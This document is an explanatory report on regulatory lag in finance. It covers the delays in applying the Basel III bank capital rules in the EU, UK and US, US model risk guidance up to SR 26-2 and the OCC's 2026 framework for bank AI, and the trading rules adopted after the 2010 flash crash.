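No major Western jurisdiction met the new date. The European Commission proposed its law in October 2021, with a start in January 2025. According to the Risk.net article *US falls behind in race to match Europe's FRTB launch date*, the EU had committed to that date by the spring of 2023, while the United States planned the same date but had not published a draft.

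Lending is mostly local, but a bank can trade bonds and derivatives from London, Paris or New York. If EU banks needed more capital for trading than American rules required, business might move to American competitors. Another Risk.net article, *FRTB start dates must align globally, says EC*, reported that the Commission was ready to change its start date for the trading-book rules to keep it aligned worldwide. On 18 June 2024, shortly after the EU passed its law, the Commission postponed those rules to January 2026. *Attention shifts to US, UK after European Union postpones FRTB* noted that banks hoped lawmakers would use the extra time to soften them. The rest of the law, including the output floor, kept its January 2025 start date, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Delays Key Part of Basel Reforms*.

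A year later the Commission moved the trading-book rules again, to January 2027. It was also considering ways to neutralise their effect on banks because other major jurisdictions were taking different approaches, according to Global Finance's *Basel III Framework Faces Reworking*. In January 2026 three industry bodies asked for another year's delay, to 2028 (Roux, 2026, *Delay EU implementation of Basel III trading rules until 2028*). They wanted banks that were ready in 2027 to be free to start then. One of the three, the derivatives association ISDA, argued in *Striking A Pragmatic Balance On EU Market Risk Capital* (2026) that jurisdictions needed time to align their rules and correct flaws in the calibration.

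EU banks had done part of the work long before. An earlier EU law required them to report to supervisors what their capital requirements would be under the new trading-book rules, while the old rules still determined how much capital they needed, as the trade publication A-Team Insight explained.

In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank supervisor within the Bank of England, postponed the whole package, including the output floor. It first proposed a start date of January 2025, then moved it to July 2025 and, in September 2024, to January 2026. In January 2025 it moved the date again, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about the American rules. It later proposed delaying the trading-book rules on internal models until January 2028.

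| | Successive start dates for the trading-book rules |
|---|---|
| Basel Committee | January 2019, January 2022, January 2023 |
| EU | January 2025, January 2026, January 2027 |
| UK | January 2025, July 2025, January 2026, January 2027 (internal models: January 2028) |
| US | January 2025, July 2025, none |

Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also attributes the European and British delays to the position in the United States. That makes American timing their main cause, though the difficulty of the trading-book rules must have made postponement more welcome.

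### The American proposals

US agencies published their first proposal on 27 July 2023, four months after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. It covered banks with at least $100 billion of assets. Compliance was to begin in July 2025 and be complete in July 2028, according to *U.S. Basel III Capital Reforms*, a summary by the consultancy Treliant. The agencies estimated that the proposal would raise the core capital requirement of affected banking groups by 16%, according to EconoTimes.

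The backlash was intense. Banking lobbies argued that the plan would make it harder for banks to serve their communities, and one of them, the Bank Policy Institute, said the agencies had broken the law and set risk weights without data. The proposal gave a lower risk weight to loans to financially sound companies, but only if the companies or their parents had shares or bonds listed on an exchange. Outside the banking industry, pension funds and investment firms objected because many of them are sound borrowers with nothing listed, as the law firm Debevoise (2026) explains. The agencies had also gone beyond the Basel standard in several places, for instance by giving home loans higher weights than the Committee's text required.

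In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a softer version that would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9%. The agencies never formally proposed it. Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, and Michelle Bowman, who had opposed the 2023 plan, succeeded Barr in 2025. By that autumn the Fed was showing other regulators the outlines of a much looser plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bowman Says Basel a Priority But Can’t Look at Capital in Vacuum* (2025).

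The agencies published the new version on 19 March 2026 and formally withdrew the old one. The Fed's board approved it by six votes to one. It applies in full only to nine banking groups: the eight American banks that regulators list among those whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and one other large bank. Other banks may opt in. On its own, the Basel part would raise these groups' core capital requirements by 1.4%. Combined with a lower surcharge for the eight and changes to the Fed's annual stress tests, it would lower them by 4.8%. These percentages cover slightly different groups of banks from the 16% and 9%, but the new version is clearly less strict.

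Bowman told the board that the proposals would bring the United States "closer to fulfilling" its commitment to the 2017 agreement (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr, who cast the only vote against them, counted "over 20 material downward deviations from the Basel III standard", while Bowman called the deviations modest.

The new version also ends the American use of internal models for lending. It replaces the two parallel calculations that the largest banks have made since 2014 with a single standardised one, and only trading desks may still use models. An output floor would therefore have little left to limit, and it would have had little effect on American banks anyway. According to the agencies' estimates, which Debevoise reproduces, the nine groups had $7.36 trillion of risk-weighted assets under their models and $7.67 trillion under the general rules. The models' total was 96% of the general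 one, far above the 72.5% floor.

Unlike the 2023 version, the new proposal had no start date, and the agencies asked the public to suggest one. On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that the Fed should finalise the rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). As of 6 December the board had not voted, but it had scheduled a vote for 10 December, according to the Fed meeting notice cited in Gayed (2026), *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*. The two other federal bank regulators, which issue the main rules jointly with the Fed, also have to approve them.

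### How many countries apply the rules

According to the Basel Committee, the output floor and the new credit-risk rules were each in force in about 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025. The standard on losses that banks suffer when the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy was in force in nearly 70%. The market risk standards, which cover banks' trading books, were in force in nearly 40%.

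Much of the gap between 80% for the output floor and 40% for market risk probably comes from the EU, where a single law covers eight of the Committee's 27 member countries. That law took effect in January 2025, which would have added about 30 percentage points to the output floor figure. The EU postponed its trading-book rules, which kept the same eight countries out of the market risk figure. The percentages also give every country equal weight, so the United States, which has eight of the roughly 30 banks that regulators consider most important worldwide, counts the same as Luxembourg.

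The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reports that in March 2026 about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding standards or would shortly do so, and that the rest had announced plans. This share is lower than the 80% for the output floor because it covers all the outstanding standards together.

A national rule can be in force without matching the international text. The Basel Committee assesses the match separately, country by country, and its timetable for checking the final standards runs to the second quarter of 2030. By then, some national versions will have applied for seven years.

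### Planned steps and moved dates

A phase-in and a postponement can delay full protection by the same number of years, but they affect banks differently. The capital schedule agreed in 2010 gave banks a figure for every year to 2019, so they could plan share issues, dividends and lending. The requirement also began to rise at once. When a regulator moves the start date instead, the old rule stays fully in force until then, and banks have no firm date for the new one. They may have to run two sets of systems, or stop work on the new set and rehire specialists later.

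Moving a date once also gives banks more reason to expect another move. A bank that expects the rules to start in January 2027 will finish its models, while one that expects January 2028 has reason to wait and spend money on lobbying instead. The industry's January 2026 request would have let each bank choose, which rewards those that had prepared but also lets the others keep the old, lower requirement for longer.

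Delay let regulators correct mistakes, such as the condition about listed companies in the 2023 American proposal, which had little to do with whether a borrower would repay. But the changes went well beyond corrections. In the United States the proposed increase shrank from 16% to 1.4% in under three years, as memories of the 2023 bank failures faded and a new administration took over. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) opens with remarks that almost two decades had passed since the crisis and that some of the rules that followed it might need recalibration. Some of the rules discussed that day were responses to the crisis that the United States had not yet adopted.

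A phase-in can also keep a late start from delaying the full rule. When Britain moved its start from 2025 to 2027, it kept 2030 as the year the output floor reaches 72.5%. British banks will therefore start at 60% instead of 50%, with fewer steps, and will reach the full floor on the original schedule if the remaining dates hold. The EU started earlier but will take longer to apply the rules in full, because of the relief that runs to the end of 2032.

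### Dates and lags

The 2010 package addresses heavy borrowing by banks, much of it short-term, on a thin layer of core capital. One measure from the time is asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that banks used to fund long-term assets through separate companies. About $650 billion was outstanding in the United States in January 2004, and the amount roughly doubled by July 2007. The table dates the practice to mid-2004, which could be off by up to two years in either direction.

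For the 2017 package, the table tracks the use of internal models to calculate capital requirements for loans. It dates that practice from January 2008, when the EU first allowed the advanced approaches. American banks didn't use them for official ratios until 2014, and the general rules limited the benefit from the start, so the American row measures the package's delay, not a period without limits on models. The table has no separate row for the trading-book rules. Banks had used models for trading losses since the late 1990s, which would give a lag of almost 30 years, but Basel 2.5 fixed part of the problem in the meantime.

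As with Basel II, the first formal proposal is the Basel Committee's, and the final text is each jurisdiction's own. For Britain, the "near-final" version of September 2024 is treated as the final text. By this method, the EU has no slippage on the output floor because it kept the start date in its own law. That date was already three years later than the Committee's first one, but those years are part of the drafting lag.

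| | Wide use | First formal proposal | Final text | First announced start | Actual start | Full strength | Recognition lag | Drafting lag | Waiting lag | Regulatory lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 package: EU (then including the UK) | About 2004 | December 2009 | June 2013 | January 2014 | January 2014 | January 2019 | 5.5 years | 3.5 years | 0.5 years (no slippage) | **9.5 years** |
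| 2010 package: US | About 2004 | December 2009 | July 2013 | January 2014 | January 2014 (largest banks) | January 2019 | 5.5 years | 3.5 years | 0.5 years (no slippage) | **9.5 years** |
| 2017 package: EU | January 2008 | December 2014 | June 2024 | January 2025 | January 2025 | January 2033 | 7 years | 9.5 years | 0.5 years (no slippage) | **17 years** |
| 2017 package: UK | January 2008 | December 2014 | September 2024 | January 2026 | Due January 2027 | January 2030 | 7 years | 9.7 years | 2.3 years (1 of slippage) | **19 years**, if the date holds |
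| 2017 package: US | January 2008 | December 2014 | None by 6 December 2026 | None | Not started | Unknown | 7 years | 12 years so far | Not begun | **About 19 years so far** |

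## US guidance on model risk from 1997 to 2026

Banks use statistical models to calculate capital requirements, decide who gets a credit card, price derivatives and flag payments that may be fraudulent. US regulators have addressed the risk of relying on these models mainly through supervisory guidance. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the main guidance in April 2011. They replaced it 15 years later, in April 2026, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little human direction.

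### A good model in the wrong place

Suppose a bank in Ohio uses its own customers' records to build a scorecard, a model that turns facts about loan applicants into a credit score. Among customers with a certain score, 2% default within a year. The bank lends $10,000 each to 10,000 new Ohio applicants with that score and loses $6,000 on each default. It expects 200 defaults, which would cost $1.2 million. The loans earn $2 million before those losses, so the expected profit is $800,000.

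The bank then uses the scorecard to sell 10,000 loans by post in Florida, where it has never had customers. Of the borrowers there with the same score, 5% default. The 500 defaults cost $3 million, and the bank loses $1 million. The scorecard still works in Ohio, but the Florida borrowers are unlike the people whose records were used to build it.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model results. The Florida loans are an example of misuse. A model can also contain an error, such as code that reads a blank income field as a high income.

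### From credit scoring to models of every kind

The OCC (1997) reported in a bulletin of 20 May that its examiners had found banks using scorecards for products, applicants or regions they weren't designed for, without checking that they worked there. Some banks had staff who could not monitor a scorecard's performance. Others overrode the scores too often, or used scorecards that might discriminate illegally. Eugene Ludwig, then head of the OCC, said that scoring models "can be used well or badly", according to American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*. Scorecards were more than 50 years old by then, but banks' use of them had grown greatly.

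Three years later the OCC extended its advice to financial models in general with *Risk Modeling*, a bulletin of 30 May 2000. The bulletin mentioned several banks whose managers had relied on wrong estimates or read too much into results, with serious consequences for profits and reputation. It told banks to have each model reviewed by people independent of its builders, and to compare the results with other models and with what later happened. It also warned that a modest change in the assumed volatility of interest rates could hide a trading loss, and that senior managers would probably not notice. The OCC rejected the common belief that a model bought from a vendor needs no checking because it has "met the market test".

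The bulletin described using unvalidated models to manage a bank's risks as potentially "an unsafe and unsound practice". US regulators can take action against a bank for unsafe or unsound practices even when it has broken no specific rule.

On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk. The OCC published it as a bulletin, *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), which replaced its 2000 bulletin. The guidance became better known as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter. The agencies wrote that banks had been using models for more complex products and to measure risk across the whole firm, partly because US capital rules based on the Basel Committee's work had encouraged them to.

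### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

SR 11-7 covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. The Federal Reserve's cover letter listed three parts of managing such a model: sound development and use, validation, and governance.

Developers had to start from a clear statement of the model's purpose, show that the data suited that purpose, explain the theory, and test the model under extreme as well as ordinary conditions. If the tests found weaknesses, banks were expected to limit the model's use.

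Validation meant checking that a model worked as intended, and the people doing it were supposed to have no stake in the result. The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", which requires critics to have incentives to find faults, the technical skill to find them, and enough influence in the bank to get them fixed. For example, a validator whose bonus depends on sales of a loan product lacks the incentive to find faults in that product's model.

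A validator at the Ohio bank would have had two chances to catch the Florida problem. Before the launch, a review of the model's "conceptual soundness" would have checked whether data from Ohio could represent applicants in Florida. After the launch, the validator would have compared forecasts with results. If the true default rate were 2% and borrowers defaulted independently, the number of defaults in a year would lie between about 173 and 227 in 19 cases out of 20. A total of 500 is far outside that range. The gap would have been visible in the first quarter, when the bank would have expected about 50 defaults and seen about 125. SR 11-7 recommended early-warning measures of this kind for models with long forecast horizons. Borrowers tend to default together in a recession, which widens the range, but a gap this large would still have called for an explanation.

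The agencies wanted banks to review every model, including those they bought, at least once a year. The board or its delegates had to approve the bank's policies on models and review them annually, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

Although SR 11-7 was guidance, it had considerable force in practice. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the agencies tied several passages to "supervisory expectations" and did not mention that the text was non-binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker.

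The FDIC adopted the guidance on 7 June 2017, more than six years after the other two agencies. The FDIC made technical changes and did not expect banks with less than $1 billion of assets to follow the guidance unless their use of models was significant, complex or risky.

### Machine learning and the 2011 guidance

SR 11-7 never named machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of applying a formula that a person has specified, but its definition of a model was broad enough to include the technique. As the newsletter Open Banker explains, AI that produces quantitative estimates counts as a model, so banks could test and govern it much as they did their older models. A bank that replaced its scorecard with a machine-learning version could document the training data, test the model on loans it had not seen, compare its results with the old scorecard's and keep watching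 for deterioration.

Some parts of the guidance fitted machine learning badly. Under SR 11-7, published research and sound industry practice were supposed to support the theory behind a model. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of variables in ways that no theory explains, so a validator can show that it predicts well without being able to explain why. Yearly reviews also suit a scorecard rebuilt every few years better than a fraud model retrained every week.

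On 29 March 2021 the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the credit union regulator asked banks how they used AI, according to Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They also asked about governance, controls and the difficulties of developing and adopting AI, as ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported. Some trading banks feared that the answers would lead to rules that stifled new models, according to Risk.net's *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*. The agencies left SR 11-7 unchanged for another five years.

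On 9 April 2021 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued a statement clarifying how SR 11-7 applied to the systems that banks use to detect money laundering. They confirmed that SR 11-7 was non-binding and that a simple tool which flags transactions on a single factor is not a model. The OCC went further in its examiners' handbook that August, saying that even if an AI system did not count as a model, a bank should manage its risk in proportion to the importance of the work it supported, according to the website State of AI.

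That advice became more relevant when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. SR 11-7 covered only methods with quantitative output, and a chatbot mostly produces text. The guidance therefore covered an AI tool that scored applicants, but probably not one that drafted letters to customers. In a footnote, regulators asked banks to apply "a rigorous control process" to more qualitative methods as well, but gave no further detail.

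The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), responding to a White House request for views on AI rules, asked regulators to clarify how model risk guidance applied to AI. The Bank Policy Institute, another bank lobby, wanted regulators to modernise "legacy model risk frameworks", which it said were delaying AI tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

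### The replacement of April 2026

The three agencies issued new guidance on 17 April 2026, again without publishing a draft for comment. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies withdrew SR 11-7 and the 2021 statement on money laundering. The OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet on models and its 1997 credit-scoring bulletin, which had been in force for almost 29 years. The FDIC withdrew its 2017 and 2021 letters.

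| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates by applying theories, techniques and assumptions | Only complex methods. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them fall outside |
| Banks in focus | All, in proportion to their use of models (for the FDIC, mainly those with at least $1 billion of assets) | Mainly those with more than $30 billion of assets |
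| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Use before validation | Possible if, for example, data is scarce, with other controls | Also possible for an urgent business need, with other controls |
| Board | Approves policies on models and reviews them yearly | No specific duties |
| Models from vendors | Evidence from the developer, independent validation and a contingency plan | An understanding of the model and continued monitoring |
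| Departure from the guidance | Falls short of "supervisory expectations" | Brings no supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks above the $30 billion line, but a smaller bank may still need to follow it if it relies heavily on complex models or does business that community banks usually don't. The OCC had already loosened its approach for small banks in October 2025, when it told them that its guidance did not require annual model validation.

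The agencies wrote that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". The FDIC's summary, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), adds the word "alone" after "guidance". Similarly, under a footnote to the joint text, regulators may still act over a violation of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank may therefore skip a recommended step without criticism, as long as its handling of models does not become unsafe as a whole.

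The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It explicitly covers other AI models, which SR 11-7 had covered only through its definition of a model. If nobody can evaluate the theory behind a model, a validator may use measures of how it reaches its results or compare it with other models.

SR 26-2 applies when a bank uses an ordinary machine-learning model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Because of the exclusion, it doesn't apply when the bank uses a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, for the same estimate, even though that method is newer and usually harder to check.

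The OCC announced that the agencies would publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The request was still planned on 9 July 2026, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). It does not appear to have been published by early December, almost eight months after the announcement.

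### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, without waiting for the answers, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, with a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The title follows an executive order published that October, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes.

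It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The examples in the table come from Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary.

| Pillar | Question for the examiner | What a bank might have |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What may the system do? | A record of its tasks, who may start it and which data it can reach |
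| Risk | How bad would a wrong output or action be? | An assessment of each use, including whether the bank could reverse a decision |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions? | A person who approves each action, or one who watches and can step in |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it? | A named owner for each use |
| Resilience | Could the bank contain a failure and keep working? | A tested way to suspend the system and a fallback process |
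| Assurance | Do the controls still work? | Test results and internal audits |

Risk may depend more on the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it than on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, a model's complexity adds to its inherent risk and helps determine whether the guidance applies. The framework sorts systems into illustrative risk tiers.

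Model risk principles remain part of the framework, but a bank can adapt them. Checks that assume the same input always gives the same output don't suit a generative system, whose answers can vary. A yearly review may come too late for a model that its vendor updates continuously.

The OCC described the framework as a "living document" that it intends to update regularly. It disclosed that AI helped prepare the text and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and there are no new expectations for banks. Almost every suggestion in it uses "may" or "could". Banks will probably still read it closely, because it shows what an examiner is likely to ask.

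### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

The agencies had a practical reason to leave generative AI out. In June, The Daily Record (2026) cited three people who said that AI was advancing far faster than regulators usually learn and write rules, and that formal guidance could soon be out of date. The history of SR 11-7 supports this concern, because the agencies took 15 years to revise it. If they had written detailed guidance on chatbots in early 2023, it would probably have concentrated on false answers and leaks of customer data, and barely covered AI agents that move money. If they had then taken as long to revise it, it would have stayed in force until 2038.

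The American Banker opinion article argues that applying the old guidance, which was meant for statistical models, to large language models made compliance uncertain and slowed careful projects. The American Bankers Association, the industry's largest lobby, welcomed the change because it left room for responsible innovation.

But the same article criticises the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. Its main concern is agents that work in a chain, where each one's output becomes the next one's input. If each of five agents is right 95% of the time and none corrects the others, the chain is right only about 77% of the time. The problem is less new than the article suggests, because SR 11-7 already advised banks to consider how models affect one another, and SR 26-2 keeps that advice. However, the advice now covers chains of ordinary models but not chains of agents.

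State officials have moved in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. On 16 September 2026 the state bank supervisors' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining banks' use of AI (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, nearly all of them well below the $30 billion threshold in the federal guidance. A week later state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system, and wanted it to reverse the federal agencies' approach to agentic AI (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

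Regulators respond that banks still have general duties. The agencies wrote in SR 26-2 that a bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said in May that banks were relying on their existing frameworks for AI, and in July she argued for a lighter touch on low-risk uses, according to American Banker. Some outsiders agree that these duties remain. Stanley (2026) accepts in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that definitive guidance may be impractical when the technology is changing this fast, but argues that banks still have to face the risks. Harker (2026) points to tools that examiners can use without new rules in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*.

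*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced AI. The regulators wanted to know whether banks used technology developed in China and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

General duties are only as strong as the supervision behind them, so the senators' objections to looser supervision matter. In February 2026, two months before SR 26-2, Elizabeth Warren and four other Democratic senators asked the OCC and the FDIC to withdraw a proposal on safety and soundness that they said would loosen oversight (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Reed, Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Blumenthal Call On OCC and FDIC*, 2026). In late October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to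 drop recent policies that made it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that these limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

The senators' point is stronger than the complaint that SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. If the guidance had covered it, banks would have had a clearer idea of good practice, but they could still have ignored the guidance without criticism, and examiners would have gained little power. General duties work for large failures, such as an agent that sends out thousands of wrong payments. They are less useful for cases like the Florida loans, where a loss of $1 million would not threaten the bank. Under SR 11-7, an examiner could object to a missing validation before any loss. Now the examiner first has to show that the bank broke the law or that its practices were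 unsafe or unsound.

The OCC's framework also weakens the claim that AI was changing too fast to write about. The OCC produced a text on generative and agentic AI less than seven months after excluding them, and promised to update it regularly so that it would not become outdated. However, it avoided telling banks what to do.

### Revision intervals and lags

The table gives the dates of the main texts and the time between each one and ChatGPT's release. Only three of them started a revision interval. The OCC's 2000 bulletin added to the 1997 one instead of replacing it, so the first interval fits that term less strictly than the other two.

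| Text | Date | Time since the previous version | Distance from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC bulletin on credit scoring | 20 May 1997 | – | 25.5 years before |
| OCC bulletin on validation | 30 May 2000 | 3 years | 22.5 years before |
| SR 11-7 | 4 April 2011 | 10.8 years | 11.7 years before |
| FDIC adoption of SR 11-7 | 7 June 2017 | Same guidance | 5.5 years before |
| Request for information on AI | 29 March 2021 | – | 1.7 years before |
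| Statement on money-laundering systems | 9 April 2021 | – | 1.6 years before |
| SR 26-2 | 17 April 2026 | 15 years | 3.4 years after |
| OCC framework for examiners | 4 November 2026 | – | 3.9 years after |

Regulatory lag is harder to measure here than for the Basel rules. The agencies expected banks to follow the guidance at once, so the whole lag comes before the final text. They published no proposals, so that lag cannot be split into recognition and drafting lags. The table below dates the wide use of banks' own models to mid-1997, as for Basel II, with the same margin of error.

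The lag for generative AI is measured from ChatGPT's release, the earliest possible start date. Banks adopted the technology later, so the true lag is shorter than the figure shown. The lag is still growing, because neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework includes guidance for banks on generative AI.

| | Wide use | Final text and start | Regulatory lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation guidance for national banks | About 1997 | May 2000 | 3 years |
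| Full guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC | About 1997 | April 2011 | **14 years** |
| Full guidance for banks that the FDIC supervises | About 1997 | June 2017 | 20 years |
| Guidance for banks on generative AI | November 2022 at the earliest | None by early December 2026 | At most 4 years so far |

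## Automated trading after the 2010 flash crash

In automated trading, computer programs decide when to buy or sell and send the orders themselves. Automated trading dominated the US stock market by 2009. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes, an event now called the flash crash. US exchanges introduced new trading halts five weeks later, but a database for tracing orders across exchanges was not complete until 2024, and a proposed rule on automated futures trading never took effect.

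### From the trading floor to the data centre

Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled most trading in its listed shares, which made up nearly 80% of the value of the US stock market. A change in regulation helped to end this. US rules had meant that other markets could not simply trade at a worse price than the best one displayed, even when a person on a trading floor took many seconds to honour it. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, removed this protection from manual quotes. Slow exchanges now risked losing orders to faster rivals, and the NYSE opened its quotes to fully automated trading in 2006.

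The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) compares trading in NYSE-listed shares before and after the change:

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volume traded on the NYSE itself | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Average time to carry out a small order on the NYSE | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average shares per trade | 724 | 268 |

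Estimates typically put high-frequency firms at half or more of all share trading. These firms trade very fast with their own money and try to end each day owning almost no shares. Many offer to buy a share at, say, $10.00 and sell it at $10.01, earning the one-cent difference. The floor traders they replaced had a duty to keep trading in bad times, in return for privileges on the exchange. High-frequency firms had neither the duty nor the privileges, and could switch off their programs when they liked.

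In January 2010 the SEC published its Concept Release on Equity Market Structure to ask whether its rules had kept pace with trading technology. One question was whether high-frequency trading firms' orders were "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed". Comments were due by 21 April, fifteen days before the crash.

### What happened on 6 May 2010

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published the official account in a joint report on 30 September 2010. At 2:32 pm New York time, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.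 For example, if reselling raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program would go from selling 900 a minute to selling 3,600, although no new buyer had appeared.

S&P 500 futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

The fall had already spread to shares. The main indices, already down more than 4% on the day, dropped another 5–6% within minutes and regained most of it by 3 pm. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had paused their programs. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The extreme prices came from "stub quotes", which firms posted to meet a duty to quote a price and never expected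 anyone to accept. The exchanges cancelled the trades.

The exchanges already had rules, dating from 1988, for halting the whole market after a large fall, but the flash crash didn't trigger them because the lowest threshold was 10% and the index fell slightly less than that.

In 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large futures orders that he meant to cancel, which made it seem that there were more sellers than there were. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, though economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

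### Trading halts and checks by brokers

The exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, responded first. FINRA filed its proposal on 18 May, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010). The new rules would require every exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The SEC (2010) approved them on 10 June and expected them to start the next day, at first only for companies in the S&P 500 and until December. In September the SEC (2010) extended the halts to the 1,000 or so companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some funds. The halts later covered almost all listed shares.

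The market access rule came next, though the SEC had published its proposal before the crash, on 26 January 2010 (WilmerHale, *A Return to Modesty*, 2010). Only brokers that belong to an exchange can trade there, and some let clients send orders through the broker's connection without checking them first, a practice called "naked access". A faulty program could run up losses in seconds that the broker would have to cover. The SEC adopted the rule on 3 November.

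The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires a broker's systems to check each order before it reaches the market and reject any that breaks a credit limit or has an implausible price or size. The broker's chief executive has to certify the controls every year. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, but the SEC gave them until the end of November to set credit limits and apply the rule to bonds.

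A year later, faulty software cost the broker Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes (Faegre Drinker, *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*). The rule already applied to Knight, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million in 2013 for breaking it. The regulatory lag therefore ends when a rule takes effect, but some firms may still lack working controls.

### Price bands and the six-year pilot

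The halts began only after a trade at a bad price had gone through, and a single mistaken trade could set one off. In April 2011 the exchanges and FINRA proposed replacing them with "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades at bad prices.

*"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that restricts trading in each share to a price band around its average over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $50, they can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If all the usual buyers disappear and the best remaining bid is $20, nobody can sell at that price. Under the earlier halts, the sale would have gone through and trading would have stopped afterwards. If the quotes stay at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading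 pauses for five minutes. The pause gives buyers time to return if the fall was a mistake and lets the price move if it was not.

The SEC approved the plan on 31 May 2012 as a one-year pilot, to start in February 2013. On the same day it lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market from 10% to 7%. The price bands did not start until 8 April 2013, and the exchanges extended the pilot six times before the SEC made it permanent in April 2019.

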